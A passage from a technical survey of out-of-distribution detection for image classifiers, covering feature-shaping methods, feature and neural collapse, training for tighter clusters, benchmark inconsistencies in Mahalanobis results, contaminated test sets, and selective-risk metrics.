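Hassan and colleagues blame two design choices in newer networks, the activation function and layer normalization. GELU and SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU, let small negative values through, and the features of ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Layer normalization rescales the entries of each vector to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. Older networks use batch normalization, which relies on averages collected from the training data. Those averages do not suit OOD inputs, and this mismatch may cause the peaks that ReAct clips.

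Negative entries are a problem for ASH and Scale. In a ReLU network, s is never smaller than t, so the exponent is at least 1 and measures how much activity lies outside the largest entries. Negative entries can make s smaller than t, or even negative. If the largest entries sum to 6 and the rest to −7, the exponent is −1/6, and the scaling shrinks the feature instead of enlarging it. Layer normalization makes such cases likely because the entries of each vector sum to zero before the learned scale and shift.

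Neither design choice explains all the results in the table. ConvNeXt-B uses both layer normalization and GELU, yet Scale did slightly better than the plain energy score on it. EfficientNet-B0 uses batch normalization, as ResNet-50 does, yet Scale failed almost completely on it. ReAct improved on the energy score on both networks where the other three methods failed. ReAct clips entries from above, which does not depend on their sum, so negative values do less harm.

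### Newer variants

DAVIS, by Hassan and colleagues, changes the features at an earlier point. In many image networks, each feature entry is the average of a map, a grid of values showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. The average does not show how the values are distributed. The maps (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both average 1, but their maxima are 1 and 4, and their standard deviations are 0 and 1.7. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the gap between ID images and textures was consistently larger for the maxima than for the averages.

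One version of DAVIS replaces the average with the maximum. The other adds a multiple of the standard deviation σ_i of each map to its average μ_i:

z_i = μ_i + γσ_i

The new feature then goes through the original last layer or into a feature-based score. Hassan and colleagues set γ without real OOD data by adding noise to ID images and treating the noisy images as outliers. They chose 0.5 for older ImageNet networks and 2 for newer ones.

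Adding the standard deviation before Scale lowered the FPR95 from 24.8% to 22.8% on ResNet-50 and from 98.7% to 47.0% on EfficientNet-B0. A standard deviation is never negative, so adding it may turn many negative entries positive and make Scale's factor meaningful again. On Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, DAVIS worked best with the nearest-neighbor score instead of an energy score, with FPR95s of 37.2% and 39.4%. Hassan and colleagues report the best combination for each network, so an engineer who had to choose one in advance might get worse results.

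AdaSCALE works like Scale, but adapts the share of entries that count as "largest" to each input. It estimates how likely the input is to be OOD from how much its strongest activations change when the image is changed slightly. In a comparison by Hassan and colleagues, AdaSCALE's FPR95 was 4.5 points lower than that of DAVIS on ResNet-50. On Swin-B, DAVIS with nearest neighbors had the lower FPR95, at 31.7% compared with 46.2% for AdaSCALE.

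## Training networks for more useful clusters

Most of the detectors above use a classifier's features as they are. Another approach is to train the classifier so that its features suit detection better, for example by tightening the clusters to leave more empty space for unfamiliar inputs to fall into. Tighter clusters improved detection in some experiments and worsened it in others, partly because training that pulls known images together can pull unfamiliar ones in with them.

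### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to the same feature. It harms detection when an OOD input lands among ID features. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give this as one reason scores based on distance or density can fail.

Neural collapse differs from feature collapse despite the similar name. It concerns only training features, and either kind of collapse can occur without the other. A network with full neural collapse might send every unfamiliar image to an empty region of feature space, and one with broad clusters might send them all into the middle of a cluster.

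A small example shows how training can discard the very property that marks an input as unfamiliar. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, shape and color. Shape is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Color has nothing to do with the class and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network computes the feature

z = (a · shape, b · color)

The labels give the network no reason to keep b large, so weight decay shrinks it. Now take an unfamiliar image with shape +1 and color 5, which is 50 standard deviations from normal. The table shows its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

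| b | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with 0.01 added to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2,500 | 24.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 2,500 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The pure Mahalanobis distance is unaffected until b reaches zero, because the training spread shrinks along with the signal. But engineers often add a small constant to the variances so that the covariance matrix has a stable inverse, and then the signal disappears well before b reaches zero. At b = 0 the feature is identical to that of a normal image, so no score based on it can distinguish the two.

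Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that this happens in networks trained on a single visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. All the classes share the same kind of image, so whatever distinguishes a tissue slide from a street photograph doesn't help tell the classes apart. They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight such datasets. On six of them, the 2,048-dimensional features effectively varied in only about as many dimensions as there were classes.

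Their remedy also trains the network to predict part of the features of DINOv2, a large model trained on varied images without labels. This part is what remains after removing the directions that separate the known classes. On images from other domains, the added training lowered the average FPR95 by 11.6 points for the Mahalanobis score and 12.9 for nearest neighbors. DINOv2's own features had an FPR95 of only 1.1% on such images but 81.2% on new classes from the same domain, so they could not replace the classifier's.

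The collapse in these networks was incomplete. In 38 of 40 training splits, OOD features on average still extended further outside the class subspace than ID features did. The assumption in the supporting theorems that both groups lie almost entirely within that subspace is therefore an idealization.

### Preserving distances

One way to prevent feature collapse is to require that different inputs keep different features. If d(x, x′) is a distance between inputs, the goal is a two-sided bound:

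K_L d(x, x′) ≤ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ K_U d(x, x′)

The lower bound prevents feature collapse, because inputs that are far apart cannot map to the same feature vector. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the feature vector.

Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020) introduced a method called SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. It uses spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector. It also replaces the last linear layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features.

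Spectral normalization by itself secures only the upper side. A layer that maps everything to zero satisfies any upper limit. The lower side comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g lengthens distances by at most a factor L < 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − L)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − x′‖

This is why the method needs a residual network, a requirement that *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) aims to remove. The guarantee also weakens with depth. Ten blocks with L = 0.5 could shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it 58-fold. Batch normalization can stretch distances too. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) notes that SNGP constrains only the convolutions, and it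 extends the constraint to batch normalization.

The lower bound cannot hold for every pair of inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and a ResNet-18 feature has 512 numbers, and any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 512 must give some different inputs the same feature. At best, the bound holds on a smaller set of realistic images. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, therefore measures input distance with a metric suited to the data. But an unfamiliar image may lie outside the set on which the bound holds.

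Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the Gaussian process was necessary. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), keeps the residual connections and spectral normalization but trains an ordinary softmax classifier. It then fits a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class's features and uses the total density at an input's features as the score. Unlike the full detector of Lee and colleagues, DDU needs no input perturbation, extra layers or OOD examples.

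They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over 25 runs:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Energy score | 94.6% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Five networks combined | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU roughly matched an ensemble of five networks with a fraction of the computation. Detection was much harder on ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the OOD set. DDU's AUROC with a ResNet-50 was 59.4%, compared with 50.7% for softmax entropy. DDU scored only 51.7% with VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

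The comparison with softmax entropy changes both the training and the score, so it does not show what spectral normalization contributes. Haas, Yolland and Rabus measured that contribution separately in an early version of *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalization, 15 times in each setting, and tested the density score on house numbers. Spectral normalization raised the mean AUROC by 1.3 points with the standard architecture and by 2.3 with DDU's small changes to it. When the networks also scaled their features to length 1 during training, spectral normalization raised the mean by 0.2 points with the standard architecture and lowered it by 0.6 with DDU's changes.

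*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. Two-sided constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on more complex ones. Preventing collapse is therefore not enough, because a network can keep two inputs apart and still place the unfamiliar one where the training features are dense.

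### Tightening and spreading classes on a sphere

CIDER, a method by Ming and colleagues, shapes the clusters directly. It scales features to length 1, so they lie on a sphere, and represents each class by a point on that sphere, its prototype μ_c. According to Wu and colleagues, one loss draws features towards the prototype of their class and another pushes the prototypes apart.

The tightening loss treats each class as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian on a sphere. Its density is proportional to exp(μ_c · z/τ), where a small temperature τ means a tight cluster. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the loss by applying Bayes' rule to equally common classes:

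L_tight = −log [exp(μ_y · z/τ) / Σ_c exp(μ_c · z/τ)]

This is cross-entropy with cosines as logits, so a longer feature can no longer lower the loss. The spreading loss penalizes similar prototypes:

L_spread = (1/C) Σ_c log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠c} exp(μ_c · μ_j/τ) ]

L_spread is smallest when the prototypes form a regular simplex. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average exponent, so L_spread is at least the average cosine between prototypes divided by τ. That average cannot be below −1/(C − 1), and L_spread reaches the resulting lower bound only if every cosine equals −1/(C − 1). With the prototypes in this arrangement, L_tight is lowest when every feature sits exactly on its prototype. CIDER's losses therefore favor the same geometry that ordinary training approaches in neural collapse.

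Lunardi and colleagues compared training methods on a large archive of time series, such as heart recordings and motion data. The table gives some of the AUROCs:

| Training and score | Near OOD | Audio | Motion | Human activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis | 91.9% | 74.7% | 84.9% | 97.0% |
| Center Loss | 92.7% | 84.2% | 85.5% | 98.6% |
| CIDER | 92.8% | 89.2% | 93.2% | 96.4% |
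| HyperTF | 93.9% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 99.1% |

Center Loss penalizes the squared distance between a feature and the center of its class. HyperTF, the paper's own method, combines the spherical loss above with separate encoders for the signal and its frequencies, so the geometry alone cannot explain its lead over CIDER. CIDER improved on ordinary training in six of the seven OOD groups, all but human activity. The gain was large for audio and motion but under one point for near OOD inputs.

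*T2FNorm* (Regmi, 2024) normalizes features during training but keeps their original length for detection. Training this way made all features shorter, especially OOD features, and improved detection with several post-hoc scores.

### Virtual outliers at the edge of a cluster

Tightening moves the known features and leaves the surrounding space undefined. VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, tries to teach the classifier that this space is unfamiliar without collecting real outliers. During training it repeats three steps:

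1. Estimate a mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix from current training features.
2. Draw many random features from each class's Gaussian and keep only the ones with the lowest density. These are the virtual outliers.
3. Add a loss that trains the energy score to distinguish real training features from virtual outliers.

The last step resembles energy fine-tuning, except that the outliers are points in feature space instead of images.

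Virtual outliers lie only slightly further from the cluster mean than typical features do. In 512 dimensions, a Gaussian feature typically has a Mahalanobis distance of about 22.6 from the mean, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws is at about 25.3, or 12% further out. The boundary can therefore be tight if the Gaussian fits well, but errors in the fit could easily put a virtual outlier where real ID features lie.

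The Gaussian also determines how much virtual outliers vary in each direction, so they hardly vary along directions in which training features hardly vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that such directions alone were enough to detect images of house numbers, so real outliers may fall in a region that VOS hardly samples. Virtual outliers also cannot directly repair feature collapse, because they have no corresponding images from which the feature extractor could learn where to map unfamiliar ones.

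Training on real outlier images can keep the features of outliers away from those of known classes. Wu and colleagues fine-tune a network with two losses. One aligns in-distribution features with the weight vector of their class, and the other makes the features of sample outliers perpendicular to all the weight vectors. On CIFAR-100, this gave an average FPR95 of 29.6%, about 8 points lower than outlier exposure. Adding the alignment loss improved detection, so tightening known classes can help when another loss keeps outliers away from them.

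### Early collapse helps, then hurts

Neural collapse tightens clusters, but it also removes variation that some detectors need. Haas, Yolland and Rabus studied this effect during training in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023). They divided each feature vector by its length before the last layer, so the classifier had to separate classes by angle alone, which sped up neural collapse. After 60 passes through CIFAR-10, NC1, the measure of spread within classes, was 0.17 with normalization and 2.69 without it.

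They used DDU's density score and trained every network from 15 random starts:

| Network and training | House numbers, mean AUROC | House numbers, worst run | CIFAR-100, mean AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary, 350 passes | 91.5% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary, 60 passes | 91.2% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 89.8% |
| ResNet-18, normalized, 60 passes | 93.8% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 92.7% |
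| ResNet-50, ordinary, 350 passes | 95.5% | 90.3% | 87.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50, normalized, 100 passes | 94.5% | 92.7% | 89.4% | 94.1% |

Normalization improved the worst runs most consistently. With ordinary training, some networks were much worse than others at detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution, and normalization narrowed this range.

Normalization changes more than the degree of collapse, so this comparison cannot show that collapse caused the improvement. A correlation within ordinary training is not conclusive either. Over 350 passes, AUROC rose as the class means approached equal angles (r = −0.89 between AUROC and the remaining deviation from equal angles), but almost anything that improves during training would correlate with AUROC in this way. There was no correlation after pass 150.

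Haas and colleagues therefore took ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained for 50 passes and continued training two copies of each. The control copy kept the cross-entropy loss, while the other switched to a loss made up only of the measures of neural collapse. After two more passes, AUROC had risen by 3.8 points on average with the collapse loss and by 0.8 in the control group. The control group never gained more than 1.7 points over 20 passes.

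Haas and colleagues counted a house number as a false positive if its score was among the 10,000 highest in the combined test set, which contains 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The count fell at first, but within 20 passes of training on the collapse loss it had grown by more than 500. Because false positives rose while the clusters were shrinking, they conclude that the network had begun to pull unfamiliar images into the class means, though they did not track individual images.

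Ordinary cross-entropy harmed detection much less. Training a normalized network for 90 additional passes added about 54 false positives on average, although continuing to 350 passes reduced detection considerably. Networks trained with the two losses had similar collapse measures, and no particular value predicted when a network would reach its best AUROC. Detection therefore depends on how a network reaches collapse as well as how far it collapses.

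### Collapse in one layer and variety in another

Hui and colleagues found that collapse can also make features less useful for learning new classes. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) divides the network into parts to try to get both good detection and transferable features. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, has an extra loss that preserves variety by pushing each feature away from its nearest neighbor in the batch. It is followed by a two-layer projector, with fixed weights in a simplex arrangement that encourages collapse, and then an ordinary trainable classifier.

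They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and used eight other datasets to test both detection, with the energy score, and transfer, meaning how well a new classifier could learn the other datasets' classes from the features:

| Network and layer | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
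| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

The more collapsed layer was always better for detection and worse for transfer. Across the layers of VGG17, the correlation between NC1 and detection error was 0.77. A VGG17 without these changes had an FPR95 of 94.9%. The method lowered it to 65%, which is a large improvement but still a high error rate.

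These comparisons are between different layers, which differ in more than collapse. The projector is deeper and closer to the classifier. A fairer test compares the same layer in networks with different degrees of collapse, and the experiments that Harun and colleagues ran on their design allow one. The table shows the projector of VGG17 after various changes:

| Change to the full method | NC1 | FPR95 |
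|---|---|---|
| Classifier also fixed as a simplex | 0.09 | 69.5% |
| No loss for variety in the encoder | 0.26 | 67.5% |
| One projector layer instead of two | 0.38 | 87.4% |
| None | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0% |
| No feature normalization | 0.58 | 68.9% |

The most collapsed version is not the best, and two versions with nearly the same NC1 differ by 22 points. Across these and the four other variants they report, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is only 0.07. Their ViT-Tiny also detected OOD inputs better than an ordinary one (an FPR95 of 83.2% compared with 90.2%), although its projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network's features. Their design works, but these figures do not support a general rule that more collapse means better detection.

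Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite effect. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and applied the Mahalanobis score to normalized features from two layers. Adding Center Loss improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This gap is small and comes from networks trained with a fixed random seed. In the experiments of Haas and colleagues, the AUROC of ordinary ResNet-18 networks on house numbers had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. Part of Ray's detector was also trained on 5,000 house-number images, and the test data included other house numbers. In the time-series experiments of Lunardi and colleagues, Center Loss raised the AUROC.

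### Why the same training can do both

Most of these results fit together if we consider how far OOD features are from a cluster relative to the cluster's own width. Tightening helps when it shrinks the spread of ID features more than it shrinks the distance to OOD features. A made-up sequence shows how detection can improve and then worsen:

| Stage of training | Spread of ID features | Distance of OOD features | Ratio |
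|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The clusters become tighter at every stage, but the ratio peaks in the middle, as AUROC did when Haas and colleagues trained on the collapse loss. NC1 depends only on ID features, so it cannot show whether the ratio is rising or falling. This would explain why it predicts detection poorly among VGG17 variants.

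The ratio can also differ between directions, so the choice of score matters. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, which depends only on the logits, so collapse could erase all the information in directions that don't affect the logits without making the score worse. Losing this information would hurt a Mahalanobis or subspace score, especially on single-domain data. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that a method that normalizes logits during training had a related side effect, leaving the features with almost no variance in many directions.

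The choice of score cannot fully explain the differing results, since Center Loss helped the Mahalanobis score on time series and hurt it in Ray's experiment. A direct test would vary how much a single layer collapses while keeping accuracy constant, repeat the training from many random starts, and apply both kinds of score to near and far OOD inputs. The intervention by Haas and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only one small network, one score and one far OOD set.

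## How results change with the network, the test set and the kind of data

Published results for the same score on the same pair of datasets can differ by more than 30 points. For CIFAR-10 against the house numbers in SVHN, Lee and colleagues reported AUROCs of up to 99.14% for the Mahalanobis score in 2018. Later papers that use Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark report 66.56% or 91.19%, depending on the version of the score.

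### Two Mahalanobis scores under similar names

The benchmark has one entry for the score computed from the last layer only, abbreviated MDS, and another for the version that combines several layers, abbreviated MDSEns. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) lists both for each test set, and *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) gives almost identical figures. Comparing like with like changes the picture:

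| Version | 2018, ResNet-34 | OpenOOD v1.5, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 93.92% | 91.19% |
| All layers | 98.37%, or 99.14% with input perturbation | 66.56% |

Differences in the networks' depth and training are enough to explain the 2.7-point gap for the last layer. Repeated training runs alone can shift such a score by about two points, as they did in experiments by Haas and colleagues. Tuning data cannot be the cause, since this version has no layer weights to fit.

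The two papers use opposite conventions for false positives, so their FPR95 figures for the last layer measure different errors. The improvement from 45.5% to 26.0% therefore does not contradict the AUROCs.

For the version with all layers, the tuning data are the most likely explanation. Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights to images from the test pair itself. Zhang and colleagues criticize such tuning as overoptimistic and instead provide 1,000 validation images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that they keep out of the test. There is no reason to expect weights chosen this way to suit house numbers. The benchmark's figure is also close to the 67.5% that Kamoi and Kobayashi got on this pair by tuning on adversarial images.

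The results on other test sets also suggest badly matched weights:

| Test set | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.10% | 99.17% |
| SVHN | 91.19% | 66.56% |
| Textures | 92.69% | 77.40% |
| Places365 | 84.90% | 52.47% |

Early layers respond mostly to simple properties such as edges and contrast. White digits on a black background differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in these properties much more than photographs of scenes do. A detector that relies heavily on early layers would therefore tend to detect the digits more easily than the scenes.

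Tuning data may not explain everything. Kamoi and Kobayashi used the same kind of adversarial tuning as Lee and colleagues, but their result was 28 points lower. In February 2024, a user of the OpenOOD code opened an issue asking for a check of how the multi-layer detector sets its number of layers, though this does not confirm a fault. Fitting the benchmark's layer weights to house numbers would test the tuning explanation directly. If the AUROC rose to about 99%, the tuning data would explain the benchmark's low result. If it stayed low, the cause would be the implementation or the network.

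The similar names have also affected later comparisons. Liu and Qin's table of fifteen scores, given earlier, lists the Mahalanobis score at 69.41% on CIFAR-10 and 60.38% on ImageNet. These are exactly the averages of the benchmark's multi-layer results over the same test sets. The last-layer score averages 87.9% and 66.7%, close to the 88.1% and 66.5% that Kim and Yoon measured.

Results can differ even between two versions of one benchmark. The Mahalanobis score averaged 66.5% on the near sets for CIFAR-10 in the first *OpenOOD* and 84.2% in v1.5, although both versions used a ResNet-18 and almost the same images. The first version used only one run per method, but the standard deviation between the three runs in v1.5 was 2.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Outlier exposure rose from 76.4% to 94.8% on the same sets, and the cause of that change is easier to identify. The first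 version used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as sample outliers, although some of its images show known classes. For v1.5, Zhang and colleagues chose 597 other ImageNet classes that don't overlap with CIFAR or the test sets.

### Known classes inside the unfamiliar set

Test sets can contain the same fault. Suppose that a share q of the supposedly OOD images are really ordinary images of known classes. A detector that separates known from unknown perfectly will still rank each of these images above a random ID image about half the time, and it will accept 95% of them at the usual threshold. Its measured results are therefore

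AUROC = 1 − q/2 and FPR95 = 0.95q

With contamination of q = 10%, the perfect detector has an AUROC of 95% and an FPR95 of 9.5%; at q = 50%, these become 75% and 47.5%. Contamination can also change the ranking of detectors, because a detector scores higher if it wrongly rejects known images like those in the contaminated test set.

In 2023, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein examined the popular out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet and found that more than half of the images in some of them contained an object from a known class. They built NINCO as a replacement and checked each of its images by hand. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 that showed known classes.

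Other faults in the test images make detection too easy. Zhang and colleagues excluded shrunk versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because the images contain obvious artifacts. A detector can flag these images by their artifacts, even if it can't detect unfamiliar scenes. This may explain why the Mahalanobis score did so much better on the shrunk LSUN images than on the cropped ones.

### New classes without a new style

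A clean test set can still differ from ImageNet in more than its classes. Photographs from another website may have different framing, lighting or subjects, and a detector may respond to those differences. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built ImageNet-OOD, a test set meant to differ from ImageNet only in its classes. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so both sets share a collection process.

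Choosing new classes was harder than excluding the names of known ones. Yang and colleagues removed every class that is a broader or narrower version of a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They removed all organisms because ImageNet-21K labels them inconsistently. They also removed classes that people can't tell apart from known ones in pictures. For example, "aqualung" has a new name, but nearly all its images show a scuba diver, which is a known class. The final set has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

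They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets. The table gives average AUROCs for seven of them:

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
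| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, whose images come from another source, ASH-B (a variant of ASH) beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, no score beat softmax confidence by as much as one point.

The last column uses ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as paintings, toys and other renditions. Here a detector should accept the restyled known objects and reject ordinary photographs of new ones. Every method scored below 50%, so they all tended to do the opposite. Softmax confidence was the least affected.

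The energy score, ViM and ReAct detected restyled images more easily than images of new classes, even when both were equally far from ImageNet. To compare them at equal distance, Yang and colleagues divided both sets into 100 groups by each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet picture, measured with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs.

A single photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognized it with 98% softmax confidence, higher than for 95% of ImageNet-OOD images. But the photograph's ViM score, which had been higher than nearly all of theirs, was now higher than only 62% of them.

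The detectors were also tested on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks have not learned any classes, so a detector of unfamiliar classes should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred ImageNet images as OOD and rated noisy ones as more in-distribution than the originals. A feature-based score therefore partly measures image properties that affect it even without training.

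These results give reason to doubt older scores on convolutional networks, but they don't show that every later score has the same problem. Mahalanobis++, which appeared afterwards, had an average FPR95 about 18 points below that of softmax confidence in Müller and Hein's study of 44 networks. That study used different test sets, and many of its networks were transformers.

In a related test they call full-spectrum detection, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID set. On the near sets for ImageNet, most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so it misclassified many of the images that detectors were supposed to accept.

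### Rejecting the classifier's mistakes

What a detector should flag depends on its purpose. A detector used to collect new kinds of objects should flag only new classes, while one used to prevent wrong answers should also reject images of known classes that the classifier mislabels. Researchers call the second aim failure detection. It counts an input as acceptable only if the classifier's answer is right, so every image from a new class must be rejected.

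With this aim, softmax confidence came first in all five of the comparisons by Yang and colleagues. For ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Detecting new classes | Detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Largest logit | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 59.3% | 55.0% |

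The largest logit beats softmax confidence at one task and loses at the other, even though the unfamiliar images are the same. The reason becomes clear if we split the ID images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

AUROC for new classes = a · A_right + (1 − a) · A_wrong

where A_right is the probability that a correctly classified ID image scores above a random OOD image, and A_wrong is the same probability for a misclassified one. A score can therefore improve by ranking the classifier's mistakes higher. For example, take an accuracy of 80%, with A_right at 88% for two scores and A_wrong at 47% for one and 50.5% for the other. Their AUROCs for new classes are 79.8% and 80.5%, although the second is no better at separating new classes from correct answers.

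Yang and colleagues compared the rankings directly and found that the largest logit and softmax confidence ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. But the largest logit ranked misclassified ImageNet images higher than softmax confidence did, which helps when those images count as ID and hurts when they count as failures.

Both aims are reasonable, but a paper that reports results for only one can mislead a reader who cares about the other. For example, a hospital that wants to avoid wrong diagnoses gains nothing from a detector that is better at accepting misclassified scans.

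### A convolutional network and a fine-tuned transformer

The ranking of detection scores also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues compared an ImageNet ResNet-50 with two transformers and found that the transformers had no clear advantage in detection, although they classified about five points more accurately. ASH and ReAct, the best post-hoc scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis score did better there.

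In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) studied this dependence in more detail. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

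One study sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the known classes in CLIP's feature space. For CIFAR-10, it placed house numbers in the mid group and scenes and textures in the far group. OpenOOD v1.5 classes all three as far. Some disagreement about "far OOD" is therefore about which images count as far.

They measured the results with AURC and AUGRC, two measures of how many wrong answers a system gives as it accepts more inputs. Imagine accepting inputs one at a time, starting with the highest score. Coverage is the share of all inputs accepted so far. For each level of coverage, one can compute two kinds of risk:

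selective risk = wrong answers accepted / inputs accepted

generalized risk = wrong answers accepted / all inputs

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. AUGRC is the average generalized risk, and lower values are better for both.

Suppose the answers to five inputs, from highest to lowest score, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so AURC is about 0.20. The generalized risks are 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so AUGRC is 0.16. If the first mistake moves to the top of the list, AURC rises to 0.50 and AUGRC to 0.24. AURC penalizes a confident mistake more heavily than AUGRC does because the first few inputs affect every later average.

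Unlike AUROC, both measures depend on how many OOD inputs the test contains. If a share q of all inputs lead to wrong answers, even a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of about q²/2, or 0.125 when q is 0.5 and 0.28 when q is 0.75. Raw values from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this problem by ranking the scores within each test and looking for top groups whose ranks do not differ significantly.

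For OOD detection, they compared unfamiliar images only with correctly classified ID images, which prevents a score from gaining by how it ranks the classifier's mistakes. They tested for mistakes on ID images separately. The table shows the scores that most consistently reached the top group:

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on ID images | Softmax confidence, GEN | Softmax confidence, GEN |
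| Near OOD | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid and far OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

GEN measures how spread out the largest softmax probabilities are. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the feature's similarity to stored training features, giving more weight to those the classifier is confident about. CTM is the largest cosine between the feature and any class's weight vector. Kernel PCA measures the error in reconstructing the feature from a curved version of the training subspace.

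GradNorm varied most strikingly, ranking among the best scores on the transformer but last of the fifteen on Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

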